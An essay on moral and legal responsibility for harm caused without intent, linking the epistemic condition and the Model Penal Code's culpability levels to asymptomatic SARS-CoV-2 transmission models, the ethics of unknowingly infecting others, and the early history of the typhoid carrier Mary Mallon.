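# Harm without intent: infections, unaware carriers and agents who know

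## Causing harm and being to blame for it

An infection has no mind, but it can kill. One person can pass it on without knowing they have it, while another can know and carry on as before without meaning to harm anyone. The victims may be equally ill in every case, but what somebody knew affects who is to blame, whom the authorities may restrain, and which precautions can work. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have the most developed vocabulary for these differences. Engineers have a separate one, which they developed for another purpose.

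### Cause and responsibility

A person can be responsible for a harm in several senses. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes them with the example of a scientist who works with a glass tube of toxic material. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, meaning that other people would have good reason to blame or punish her in particular. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as checking the tubes for cracks. If she skipped that check, she may be to blame even though she never wanted anyone to die.

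Moral responsibility for an outcome requires some causal involvement in it, though ordering someone else to bring it about counts. But a person can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can cause an outcome but lacks the general capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who has those capacities may still not deserve blame for flipping a switch that sets off an explosion if they had no reason to expect one.

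### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility and hold that a person who meets both is responsible. The control condition concerns whether the person acted freely enough. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, concerns whether the person was aware of what they were doing. Some philosophers treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition, because they think people do not really control what they do not know they are doing.

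The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) works through the knowledge condition with a man named John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. There are four things of which John might need to be aware before he is to blame:

- what he is doing (starting a treadmill with Mary on it, as opposed to turning on a light);
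- what makes it wrong;
- what might follow from it;
- that he could do something else.

Philosophers dispute the details of each. Some think John is to blame only if he foresaw the kind of injury Mary suffered, while others think it is enough that he foresaw harm to someone. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

"Knowledge" is also a slightly misleading name for the condition. In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he had no good grounds for believing it was poison. He believed it anyway, he was right, and she died. Strictly speaking, Dorfman did not know that he was poisoning her, but this does nothing to excuse him, so the condition seems to require belief rather than knowledge. The belief may not have to be in the person's mind at the time.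 A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy. Philosophers who insist on conscious awareness must either excuse the babysitter or find an earlier fault. Most accept that an earlier fault can matter, so John may be to blame after all, for what is called culpable ignorance, if he threw away the instruction booklet unread.

### One meal, five cooks

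Criminal courts need sharper categories than these because they have to reach verdicts. In the United States, the standard set comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 as a model for legislatures. According to *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, about two-thirds of the states have adopted at least parts of it. The Code contains four culpable states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Lawyers call the required state of mind *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". There is also strict liability, which requires no proof of any of the four.

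*The Neural Basis of Moral Judgement for Self and for Others* recounts a scenario from research on moral judgment in which a daycare worker serves spoiled meat to the children in his care. In one version, he believes the meat is fresh because of the sealed package and the expiration date. In the other, he knows it is spoiled and cooks it to save money. The table extends the scenario to five cooks to show how the categories apply when the meat is the same and the same children fall ill.

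| Category | What the prosecution must show about the illness | The cook |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it was the cook's conscious object | Wants the children to be ill and picks the meat for that reason |
| Knowledge | The cook was aware that it was practically certain | Wants only to save money, but is aware that meat this rotten will almost certainly make them ill |
| Recklessness | The cook consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Notices a smell, thinks that someone might fall ill, and serves the meat |
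| Negligence | The cook should have been aware of such a risk | Never looks at the package, on which the date passed two weeks ago |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the cook's state of mind | Checks the seal and the date, both of which are misleading, and cooks with care |

The reckless cook and the negligent cook create the same risk, and the only difference is that the reckless cook has thought of the danger. Recklessness requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, and negligence requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. A cook who misreads a smudged label may therefore be careless in the everyday sense without being criminally negligent. If the definition of an offence does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so the negligent cook is guilty only if a legislature has written an offence for which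 negligence is enough.

Under the Code, the court considers each element of an offence separately, so it would ask whether the money-saving cook knows that the meat is spoiled and also whether he knows that the children will fall ill. He certainly knows that the meat is spoiled. If he thinks that thorough cooking will probably make it safe, he is at most reckless about the illness. He would then be guilty of "knowingly serving spoiled food", if that were an offence, but not of "knowingly causing illness". Refusing to check would not help him, because awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

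In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people, who sit on juries, see these distinctions. Their five experiments drew on 150 short scenarios. In one set, which the ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds* describes, a man named John drops wooden planks onto a bike trail. At one extreme he plans to injure noisy bikers, and at the other a sudden wind tears the planks from his hands. Participants reliably separated purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without reading the Code's definitions. They did not reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct, even with the definitions. The distinction between knowing and reckless conduct is also the newest. Shen and colleagues trace the idea of a separate category for harms that a person does not desire but regards as virtually certain to an American legal treatise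 of the 1830s, whereas the distinction between careless and blameless accidents is ancient. Confusing "knowing" with "reckless" matters most in homicide cases, where the choice between them can greatly change a defendant's sentence.

Strict liability does not depend on a person's state of mind. The Code limits it to minor offences, called violations, and to offences in other statutes whose legislators plainly meant to impose it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a state statute on the same pattern, requires one of the four states of mind for murder, felonies and misdemeanors but not for violations.

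The best-known American example comes from food law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the defendants were Acme Markets, a large food chain, and its president. According to the Court, the trial evidence included an April 1970 letter in which the Food and Drug Administration told the president of insanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In 1971 inspectors found similar conditions, with signs of rodents, in Baltimore. The company pleaded guilty and the president did not. The Court held that an officer with enough authority must look for violations, correct them and take steps to prevent them, and that he can be guilty without having done anything actively wrong himself. The letter makes the president an imperfect example of an unaware defendant. But the rule bases his liability on his position, and in that respect it resembles role responsibility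 more than blame for a choice.

### How bad the harm is, and how bad the conduct

The five meals are equally harmful, but the five cooks are not equally to blame. A person can also be to blame without causing any harm. *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* used 24 short stories that varied belief and outcome separately. In one of them, a woman named Grace puts white powder into a friend's coffee, believing it is either sugar or poison, and the friend either dies or survives. If Grace mistakes poison for sugar, the friend dies but there is nothing obvious to blame Grace for. If she mistakes sugar for poison, she has tried to kill her friend, who is unharmed. Severity and blame therefore have to be measured separately, because neither is a guide to the other.

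People also consider outcomes when they judge. *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* reports a finding by the psychologist Fiery Cushman that judgments about punishment depend on both the agent's state of mind and the agent's causal link to the harm. Philosophers call this puzzle moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the case of two conscientious drivers who both forget to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail on both cars, but a child is in the path of only one. Most people blame that driver more. Yet most people also accept what the entry calls the Control Principle, that moral assessment should depend only on what is within a person's control, and neither driver controlled where the child was.

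The philosopher Michael Zimmerman replies that the unlucky driver is responsible for more things, but not to a greater degree. American law generally punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, but the *Model Penal Code* prescribes equal punishment for attempts and completed crimes in at least some offences. The puzzle is acute for infectious disease, because one of two equally careless people may infect nobody while the other starts an outbreak.

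### With no agent, with an unaware agent, with an aware one

A coarser division than the Code's is often more useful for preventing harm. A blind process, such as the bacteria multiplying in the meat, does harm without goals, beliefs or choices. An agent chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs, and may or may not be aware of the danger. The negligent cook and the cook misled by the label are unaware of it, while the other three are aware. Awareness here includes awareness of a mere risk, so the reckless cook belongs with the poisoner, even though the poisoner is far more to blame.

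A human body can also be part of a process that no one is directing. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reflex, a convulsion or a movement during sleep is not a voluntary act, and the scientist who stumbles with a fly in her eye comes close to that. A carrier is a person or system that passes on something harmful, often without suffering from it. A human carrier may do this just by breathing.

In practice, a warning changes what the unaware cook does if he cares about the children. It has no effect on bacteria, and the poisoner already knows of the danger. Once the cook has read the warning, he can no longer plead ignorance if he serves the meat anyway.

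Early lawmakers also distinguished blame from restraint. Shen and colleagues quote a rule from the laws of King Alfred, the ninth-century Anglo-Saxon ruler, which follows the Book of Exodus almost word for word. An ox that gores someone to death must be stoned. Its owner is not liable if the ox had been pushing with its horns for days and he did not know. If he knew and failed to shut it in, he must die too. The community removes the ox in either case because it is a hazard, a source of possible harm whether or not anyone is at fault, while the owner's punishment depends on whether he knew of the danger.

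### Safety and security

Engineers make the same division when they try to prevent harm, and it produced two professions. Safety engineering developed to deal with machines whose parts wear out and break and operators who make mistakes, while security engineering developed to deal with opponents. Menon and Vidalis describe safety as protection from accidental failures that lead to harm and security as protection from malicious attack, with the two fields using different techniques to assess threats and different criteria for accepting risk. Schneier's foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001) contrasts "Murphy's computer", which must work despite random faults, with "Satan's computer", Anderson's phrase for a machine that must work while an intelligent adversary tries to make it fail at the worst possible moment.

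These assumptions lead to different designs. Suppose that a refrigerator has two identical temperature alarms and that each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both alarms fail on the same day about once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), so the second alarm adds a great deal of safety for little money. But an adversary who has learned how to silence one alarm can silence the other on the same night. The failures then have a common cause, and multiplying their probabilities no longer gives the right answer. Menon and Vidalis list redundancy, the use of spare components, among the safety practices that do not carry over well to cyber security. Anderson, in *Safety and Security*, notes that the safety and security communities follow similar processes in different languages, and that people accept different levels of risk once an adversary is present.

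A clear date label in the daycare kitchen protects the children from a cook who would heed it, but it also shows a poisoner which meat is old. Stopping a poisoner requires a lock, a second person watching or careful hiring. Throwing out old meat every evening protects against both ignorance and malice because it removes the hazard, although a determined poisoner can bring something else.

An infection fits neither profession's picture very well. A virus has no plan, so there is nobody to deter or outguess. But its harms are not independent accidents, because each case makes further cases more likely, and variants that happen to get past a precaution leave more copies than those that do not.

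## SARS and COVID-19: how infection spreads through people who feel well

Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, spread across several countries in early 2003 and killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it. SARS-CoV-2, the related coronavirus that causes COVID-19, has killed millions and still circulates. A key reason for the difference, according to Thompson, Bansal and colleagues in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, is that a substantial share of SARS-CoV-2 infections come from people who have no symptoms when they pass the virus on.

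People with SARS usually knew they were ill before they became very infectious. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) reports that the amount of virus in patients' airways and faeces peaked 5 to 10 days after the illness began. Detailed studies of SARS clusters had not confirmed any transmission from people without symptoms. A hospital that admitted someone with a fever therefore had a few days in which isolating the patient could prevent most of the harm.

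The incubation period is the time from infection to symptoms, and the latent period is the time from infection to infectiousness. In SARS, infectiousness peaks well after symptoms begin (Demers, Fagan and colleagues, 2023, *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*). In COVID-19, the latent period is often shorter than the incubation period, so people can infect others while they still feel well.

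### How much isolation can achieve

Fraser and colleagues asked when isolating people with symptoms is enough, on its own, to stop an outbreak. Their answer depends mainly on two numbers. R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. θ (theta) is the share of transmission that comes from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them. An outbreak grows as long as each case leads, on average, to more than one other.

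In the derivation, β(τ) is the rate at which an infected person infects others τ days after catching the infection, and S(τ) is the probability that the person still has no symptoms on that day. Adding up β(τ) over the whole infection gives R0. Adding up β(τ) × S(τ) gives R0 × θ, the number of infections the person causes while free of symptoms. The other R0 × (1 − θ) infections happen after symptoms appear.

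Now suppose that the authorities isolate people as soon as they have symptoms, with efficacy ε. An efficacy of 0.9 can mean that they completely isolate nine people out of ten, or that they cut everyone's infectiousness by 90%. Either way, isolation prevents a share ε of the infections that happen after symptoms appear and none of those that happen before. The new reproduction number is

R = R0 × θ + R0 × (1 − θ) × (1 − ε) = R0 × [1 − ε(1 − θ)].

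With perfect isolation (ε = 1), this reduces to R0 × θ, which is below 1 only if θ is below 1/R0. So even perfect isolation fails if the average infected person infects one or more others before feeling ill.

Suppose an infection has an R0 of 3 and isolation has an efficacy of 0.9. If θ is 0.1, R is 3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.57, and 100 cases lead to about 6 in the fifth round of transmission. If θ is 0.5, R is 3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.65, and 100 cases lead to more than 1,200 in the fifth round. Better isolation alone would not stop the spread when θ is 0.5, because even perfect isolation would leave R at 1.5. When θ is 0.1, an efficacy of about 0.75 would be enough to bring R below 1.

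Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four infections from published studies. The last column of the table shows 1/θ, the value R0 must stay below for perfect isolation alone to work.

| Infection | R0 | θ | R0 must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong; just over 1 to 7 across several epidemics | Under 11% | 9 or more |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 5, if θ is 20% |
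| Pandemic influenza | At most 21 | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV in the general population | Above 1, at most about 5 | 80 to 100% | 1 to 1.25 |

SARS is the easiest of the four to control, and effective isolation of patients should be enough. The figure of 11% is a deliberate overestimate, because Fraser and colleagues chose assumptions that would make θ as large as possible. For smallpox, isolation with 90% efficacy might not be enough, but adding contact tracing should control it even at the highest plausible R0. Fraser and colleagues expected influenza to be very hard to control with either method. Self-isolation by AIDS patients and contact tracing would have done little early in the HIV pandemic, because people can pass on HIV for years before they develop AIDS.

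The influenza estimates are based on limited evidence. The upper limit for R0 comes from one outbreak at a boys' boarding school in 1978, and the timing of infectiousness comes partly from an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory. However, the contrast with SARS holds even if the estimates are inexact.

θ is not a fixed property of a virus. Patients who have symptoms but are still at home infect people too, so in practice θ has to include everything that happens before isolation. In Hong Kong, delays of two days or more between the first SARS symptoms and admission to hospital persisted throughout the outbreak, though they became shorter as officials urged people to report early. The definition of symptoms matters as well. Smallpox patients have a fever before the rash, so fewer transmissions count as silent if people isolate at the fever. Public information can therefore lower θ,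 provided that there is a symptom for people to notice.

Contact tracers can start from a patient with symptoms and alert that patient's contacts, including carriers who feel well. Fraser and colleagues found that tracing can cut transmission by up to another factor of four when isolation is already more than 90% effective. But if θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, is very high, too few chains of infection include a sick person early enough for tracing to work.

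The model describes a best case, in which everyone mixes equally and isolation and tracing are immediate. A few superspreading events caused a large share of SARS cases, and isolating the patients behind them early would have prevented far more cases than isolating an average patient. Thompson and colleagues treat R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb and add other factors, including how quickly one case leads to the next and how distinctive the symptoms are. An infection that spreads from one person to the next within three days gives tracers little time, even if its R0 and θ match those of a slower one.

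### Silent transmission of SARS-CoV-2

In 2020 two groups of modellers tried to measure how COVID-19 spread through people who felt well. Moghadas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks*, simulated 10,000 individuals with the demographics of New York City. They started each run with one infection, set R0 at 2.5 and averaged 500 runs. In line with earlier data, infectiousness in the model peaked 0.7 days before symptoms began, and the infectious stage before symptoms lasted 2.3 days on average.

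They ran the model with two published estimates of how many infected people never develop symptoms:

- With 17.9% of infections asymptomatic, people who later fell ill caused 48% of transmission before their symptoms began, and people who never fell ill caused 3.4%.
- With 30.8% asymptomatic, the shares were 47% and 6.6%.

θ is therefore between 51% and 54%. With an R0 of 2.5 it would have to be below 40% for isolation to work, and perfect isolation would leave R at about 1.3. The simulation gave the same verdict. Even when everyone with symptoms isolated immediately and had no more than three contacts a day, more than a quarter of the population caught the virus. To keep the total below 1%, the authorities would also have had to find and isolate 33% to 42% of the people without symptoms. Moghadas and colleagues call this a lower bound, since some people with symptoms will always fail to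 isolate.

The model's estimate that people who never fall ill contribute little to transmission depends on its assumption that they are only about 11% as infectious as people about to develop symptoms. Emery, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess*, looked for better evidence in an outbreak on a cruise ship. The ship left Yokohama on January 20, 2020, with a passenger who developed symptoms three days later. It returned on February 3, and passengers went into quarantine the next day. Health workers eventually tested many people regardless of symptoms, which is rare in an outbreak and makes it possible to estimate how many infections would otherwise have been missed.

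Emery and colleagues fitted a transmission model to the dates of symptoms and tests. They estimated that 1,304 people, about 35% of those on board, caught the virus and that 74% of them never had symptoms (95% range 70% to 78%). More than half of the infections were still undetected when people left the ship. The team also estimated that people who never had symptoms caused 69% of infections, with a much wider range of 20% to 85%.

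The range is wide because the data were insufficient to determine how infectious these people were. Frequent contact with mildly infectious people and rare contact with highly infectious people would have produced much the same outbreak. There is still reason to doubt that their role was negligible. If people who never fell ill were less than a quarter as infectious as people with symptoms, then each person who fell ill would have had to infect at least 15 others. Emery and colleagues consider values above 20 unlikely even for a cruise ship.

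The two studies disagree less than they appear to. The 17.9% that Moghadas and colleagues used also came from the *Diamond Princess*, but from an earlier analysis that counted only diagnosed cases and so missed infections that no test caught. The 69% describes an outbreak in which people with symptoms soon left the ship, so most of the remaining transmission had to come from people without symptoms. Emery and colleagues warn against treating it as a constant, and it is not an estimate of θ at the start of an uncontrolled outbreak. The figure of roughly one half is the better guide to that, and it was already too high for isolation alone to control the spread.

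Testing can detect infections in people without symptoms, but when tests are scarce, it may be better to give more of them to people with symptoms. Demers and colleagues modelled ways of dividing a limited daily supply of tests between people with symptoms and everyone else. Transmission before symptoms made the disease harder to control. Yet it sometimes lowered the share of tests that should go to people without symptoms, depending on how transmissible the infection was and how long its latent period lasted. A test is more likely to find a case in someone with a cough than in someone who feels well, whose test will usually be negative.

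### How a virus gets past a defence without a plan

A virus can become better at spreading while a government has restaurants closed, without foresight or any knowledge of the closure. As the virus copies itself inside infected people, errors called mutations occur. Some change how easily it spreads, how soon a person becomes infectious or how well existing immunity works against it. Versions that infect more people leave more copies, so they make up a growing share of all cases. Most mutations give the virus no such advantage.

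An invented example shows how this can mislead a health authority. Suppose restrictions hold the reproduction number of the existing virus at 0.9. There are 1,000 cases of it and 10 cases of a new variant that spreads 50% more easily, so the variant's reproduction number is 1.35. Total cases fall for nine rounds of transmission, from 1,010 to about 540, and the restrictions seem to be working. By the twelfth round the variant has overtaken the older virus and the total is rising, although nobody has relaxed the restrictions.

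Something similar happened in Britain with the Alpha variant. Thompson and colleagues describe how its emergence led to a surge of COVID-19 cases, and the government needed stringent restrictions to limit its spread. They add that the pressure towards easier transmission is especially strong soon after a virus has passed from animals to humans, when it is still poorly adapted to its new host. An outbreak that a few measures can control at first may therefore need more later.

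A virus adapts differently from a human opponent, although the results can look alike. A burglar can read about a new lock and prepare before anyone installs it, but a virus adapts only through variants that have already arisen in somebody, so keeping the next measure secret has no benefit. Fewer infections mean less illness and also fewer chances for a mutation that helps the virus spread. A defence can also change which mutations are useful. If hospitals isolate everyone with a fever, a variant that spreads before the fever starts gains an advantage.

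### Whether unknowing transmission is killing

Most people who passed on COVID-19 without symptoms knew there was a pandemic but did not know whether they were infected. If one in 200 people who feel well carries the virus, someone who feels well can know when entering a shop that they have roughly a 0.5% chance of carrying it. If they do carry it, they are an unaware carrier who knows of the risk, and the categories of criminal law do not obviously settle what they have done if somebody they infect dies.

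Davis (2022), in *The Ethics of Killing in a Pandemic*, argues that people who unknowingly pass on a fatal infection have killed. He holds that whether an act is a killing depends on the person's causal role. Everyone would call it killing if someone deliberately passed on the virus and the victim died, and removing the intention does not change the chain of causes. He therefore objects to slogans such as the British government's "Stay home. Protect the NHS. Save lives", because a person who takes a taxi home instead of driving drunk has avoided killing somebody rather than saved a life.

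The wording matters because most people believe they must sacrifice more to avoid harming others than to rescue them. If staying at home counts as rescuing others, it looks like generosity and people may feel free to decline, but if it counts as not killing them, people need a much better reason to go out.

One objection to calling the carrier a killer is that the virus does the killing and the carrier at most makes it possible. Davis answers, in an endnote to the manuscript of *The Ethics of Killing in a Pandemic*, that a bullet kills too, yet we still say that the shooter killed. He leaves a harder problem open. If A infects B, B infects C and C dies, then counting A as a killer would make the first patient in the pandemic the killer of millions. With R at 0.57, one infection leads on average to about 1.3 further infections before the chain ends. With R above 1, the expected chain keeps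 growing until immunity or some new measure stops it. The harm from one visit to a bar therefore depends largely on what everyone else does.

It is also possible that the victim would have caught the virus anyway. *A Scalar Approach to Vaccination Ethics* gives the example of Jackie, who gets vaccinated to protect her uncle, and treats her reason as weaker the more likely it is that one of his many other contacts will infect him. That likelihood affects how much good a precaution is likely to do, but if Jackie did infect him, it does not change the fact that she did.

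### Whether mutual risk is an excuse

Even if unknowing transmission is killing, it may not be wrong. Davis accepts that a nurse who infects someone while doing necessary work may be justified because the work saves more lives, and that a prisoner who cannot keep away from others may have done nothing wrong. He is mainly concerned with ordinary voluntary contact in shops, bars and workplaces. The most popular defence of such contact is that everyone takes the same risk. Each person endangers the others and accepts the danger in return, as boxers do, so perhaps nobody has a complaint.

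Davis's first main reply is that accepting a risk is different from giving up a right. Someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood at night accepts the risk of a mugging, but the mugger still wrongs them. This is true even when two people put each other at risk. If Alice and Bernice are both driving drunk and Alice injures Bernice, Alice's driving is still unacceptable. Davis's second reply is that the risks are seldom equal. A healthy 25-year-old and a 70-year-old with a weak immune system may stand in the same queue, and neither knows enough about the other to make a fair bargain.

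A more careful version of the defence is that society could permit shopping as a general practice during an epidemic if shopping is valuable enough, the risks are low and fairly shared, and everyone wears a mask. A shopper who followed these rules would wrong nobody, even if someone died. Davis objects that particular facts can override the practice. If a shopper suspects that they are unusually likely to be infectious today, the general value of shopping does not justify the trip.

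That is true, but it shows only that rules for people with ordinary information do not cover people with special information. Davis still needs to show that a shopper who has only ordinary information and keeps to sensible rules wrongs the person they infect. He accepts that, on his view, a careful motorist in a well-maintained car who kills a pedestrian in a freak event has killed wrongfully, although the motorist is hard to blame. Readers who think that wrongness depends on what a person could reasonably have known will reject this, but they can still agree with Davis about the drunk drivers and the unequal risks in the queue.

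### Which precautions people owe one another

In *Is there a moral obligation not to infect others?*, Harris and Holm (1995) argued that people have a duty to avoid making others ill when they can. They chose colds and influenza as examples to show that the duty does not depend on how frightening a disease is. Someone with influenza who goes to work can be almost certain of infecting a colleague, and influenza then killed about 2,000 people a year in the Netherlands alone.

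They also placed limits on the duty. An employee who loses wages by staying at home does so for the benefit of others, so society can reasonably expect this only if it provides protection and compensation. A sick person who lives alone may go to the shop rather than starve. One who lives with others need not leave home to protect them unless the danger is extreme, because home is a sick person's last refuge.

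Harris and Holm mainly address people who know or believe that they are ill. They note that many diseases spread before the infected person feels ill, and say that making carriers pay compensation would raise serious moral problems if it penalised those who did not know they were infected. The figures for COVID-19 show that if everyone with symptoms had perfectly fulfilled a duty not to infect others, about half of the transmission would have remained and the outbreak would still have grown.

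In *Obligatory precautions against infection*, the philosopher Marcel Verweij (2005) argues that the duty to take precautions binds people who know they carry a disease, those who know they are at increased risk, and even those who know they are healthy. A healthy person can catch an infection tomorrow and pass it on the day after.

Once the duty applies to everybody, its limits are hard to define. Almost any contact can transmit something, and a person who took every possible precaution would hardly leave the house. Philosophers usually criticize utilitarianism, the view that people should always do what is best for general welfare, for demanding too much. Verweij thinks utilitarians can avoid this problem for diseases like influenza, but that contractualists, who base duties on principles that people could justify to one another, have more difficulty. Contractualists can argue that others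 can and should protect themselves, which limits what each person owes. But Verweij believes their theory still requires precautions that seem too demanding.

Davis is less troubled by heavy demands if they are temporary, and he thinks morality can require a week of isolation. More than a year of it is different, and he concludes that the pandemic's length makes occasional lapses less blameworthy, though still wrong. He thinks uncertainty, changing rules and economic pressure also lessen the blame, and that people who had behaved in the same way were in a poor position to criticise. He is less lenient towards those who knew that masks and distance would help and ignored them anyway.

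On a sensible reading of these arguments, the precautions a person should take depend on what they can know and how burdensome the precautions are. Someone with a fever should stay at home if they can afford to. Someone who just spent an evening with a sick friend has a reason to take a test or postpone a visit to a grandparent, even if they feel well. Everyone else should take less burdensome precautions, such as wearing a mask in a crowded room during a wave. These matter most when θ is high, because they are the only ones that don't depend on somebody first noticing symptoms or a possible exposure.

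### Blame when the outcome is luck

The philosopher Roger Crisp invented two carriers whose cases differ only in outcome. As *Accepting Moral Luck and Taking Responsibility in Public Health Crises* (Tigard, 2022) retells them, Linda and Ulla each carry COVID-19 without knowing it. Each breaks lockdown rules and drives hundreds of miles to see her father in a care home, and the police stop and fine each of them on the way. Linda infects nobody, but Ulla infects her father, the infection spreads through the home, and several people die.

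Crisp holds that the two women are equally to blame, since their intentions were the same and the rest was luck. He thinks both should feel guilty about the risk they took, but that Ulla need not feel further guilt about the deaths. Tigard agrees that neither woman meant harm, but points out that they differ from a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, because they knew about the outbreak and the rules, and the police had just reminded them. They were negligent even though they did not know they were infected.

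Tigard proposes that Ulla should take responsibility afterwards by apologising, acknowledging the loss and helping to prevent another, even if other people have no right to blame her more than Linda. Shrugging off the deaths would reveal a fault in her character. This plausibly explains why people expect more of Ulla, and it is consistent with judging the two journeys equally.

*Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health* argues that people who caught COVID-19 at a bar or a gym did not deserve blame or shame, since nearly everyone would be infected in the long run. The argument expressly covers getting infected, not infecting others. That distinction is hard to maintain when people can spread the virus without knowing they have it, because catching it is the first step towards passing it on. The argument is stronger once most people have some protection and a further infection endangers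 few others.

Interviews with COVID-19 survivors in Vietnam suggest that blame ordinarily depends on what people could have known. Early on, according to *Uneven stigma loads*, people tended to see an infection as a sign of misbehavior. The blame faded as cases multiplied and nobody could trace who had infected whom. One man from Da Nang said there had been too many cases for anyone to know whom to blame.

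### Restricting people who may not be infected

Lockdowns and quarantines restrict people whether or not they deserve blame. *Capitalism, COVID‐19 and lockdowns* objects that a government may not treat a potential carrier as an aggressor unless it proves beyond reasonable doubt that the person is infected and is either negligent or wants to infect others. For SARS, requiring proof of infection might have worked, because fever came before most of the risk of transmission. For COVID-19, it would have kept governments from acting against about half of transmission, because proof would usually have come too late.

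Wilkinson, in an article on self-defence as a justification for public health measures, finds that the justification is not significantly limited when people are not responsible for their condition. *Health policy and innocent threats*, by Kamm, discusses a well-known example of this idea from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A woman is trapped in a house with a rapidly growing baby that will crush her, and Thomson thinks she may defend herself even though the baby is entirely innocent.

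The example supports restraint without blame, but the woman knows that the baby is a threat. A lockdown restricts many people of whom only a few are infected, so its defenders must also show that the restriction is proportionate to the small chance that each person will harm others. Restriction is easier to justify for a known carrier, such as the cook Mary Mallon, though confinement may last much longer. It is also easier to justify if the authorities have first offered a milder measure. *Infection control for third-party benefit* suggests that people who refuse a voluntary precaution that poses minimal risk to them may become partly culpable for the danger they pose, which weakens their objection to compulsion.

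## Mary Mallon before and after she was told

Mary Mallon emigrated from Ireland to New York as a teenager in 1883 and cooked for wealthy families. In 1907 health officials identified her as a carrier of typhoid fever, the first healthy carrier found in the United States. They confined her for almost three years, released her on condition that she stop cooking, and confined her again in 1915 after an outbreak at a hospital where she was the cook. She was still confined when she died in 1938. Some of the outbreaks linked to her came before anyone had warned her and the largest came after, but she seems never to have believed the warning.

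Typhoid is a bacterial infection of the intestine. People catch it from food or water contaminated with an infected person's faeces, and before antibiotics it killed about one patient in ten. Most survivors soon stop shedding the bacteria, but 2 to 3% become chronic carriers, usually because the bacteria persist in the gallbladder. These carriers feel well, so all the transmission they cause counts towards θ, the share that happens without symptoms, and isolating the sick doesn't prevent it. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch argued in 1902 that healthy people could spread typhoid. Long writes in *Mary Mallon and Typhoid Fever* that the idea was still largely unknown outside science when officials first applied it to Mallon.

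### Seven households

In the winter of 1906, the owner of a summer house at Oyster Bay, Long Island, feared that nobody would rent it again after a typhoid outbreak there, so he hired a sanitary engineer named George Soper to find the cause. Six of the eleven people in the household had fallen ill between August 27 and September 3. *Typhoid Mary* (Soper, 1919) describes how Soper ruled out the milk, the drains and the water. He suspected clams from a polluted shore until he learned that the family had eaten none for six weeks before the outbreak, which is longer than typhoid takes to develop.

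But the family had changed cooks on August 4. Heat kills typhoid bacteria, so a cook was an unlikely source, but Mallon had also made ice cream with cut-up peaches. An employment agency that had placed her helped Soper trace part of her previous ten years. She had worked for eight families, and typhoid had appeared in seven of the households. The eighth consisted of three elderly people who he thought might have been immune.

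| Date | Place | Cases | What people believed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1900 | Mamaroneck, New York | 1, a visitor | He caught it before he arrived |
| December 1901 | New York City | 1, a laundress | Nobody investigated |
| June 1902 | Dark Harbor, Maine | 8 | A servant brought it and polluted the water tank |
| June 1904 | Sands Point, New York | 4, all servants | Something in the servants' quarters caused it |
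| August–September 1906 | Oyster Bay, New York | 6 | The water was contaminated |
| October 1906 | Tuxedo, New York | 1, a laundress | The cause was unknown |
| January–February 1907 | New York City | 2, one of them fatal | The diagnosis was in doubt |

The evidence is stronger for some households than for others. Mallon had cooked at Mamaroneck for three years without any cases before the visitor fell ill. At Tuxedo, where there had been no typhoid for several years, the laundress fell ill two weeks after Mallon arrived. Soper's article misdates the Mamaroneck case to 1904, although he also calls it the earliest in the record. Fenigsohn's *Typhoid Mary*, a review of the historian Judith Walzer Leavitt's book on the case, dates the first infections to 1900.

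### Arrest, release and return

Soper found Mallon in early 1907 at the New York house where the last two patients in the table had fallen ill. He expected her to be as eager for an explanation as he was, but their conversation ended almost immediately. He tried again with a physician, waiting for her at the top of the stairs in a tenement where she often visited a friend. They explained their suspicions and asked for samples of her urine, faeces and blood. She refused and reminded them of Dark Harbor, where her employer had rewarded her with money for helping to nurse the sick.

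Soper then took his findings to the New York City Department of Health, and on March 19, 1907, officers brought Mallon to a hospital after a struggle. Her stools contained large numbers of typhoid bacteria. The department detained her without a court order and later moved her to North Brother Island in the East River, where she lived in a cottage on the grounds of a hospital for contagious diseases.

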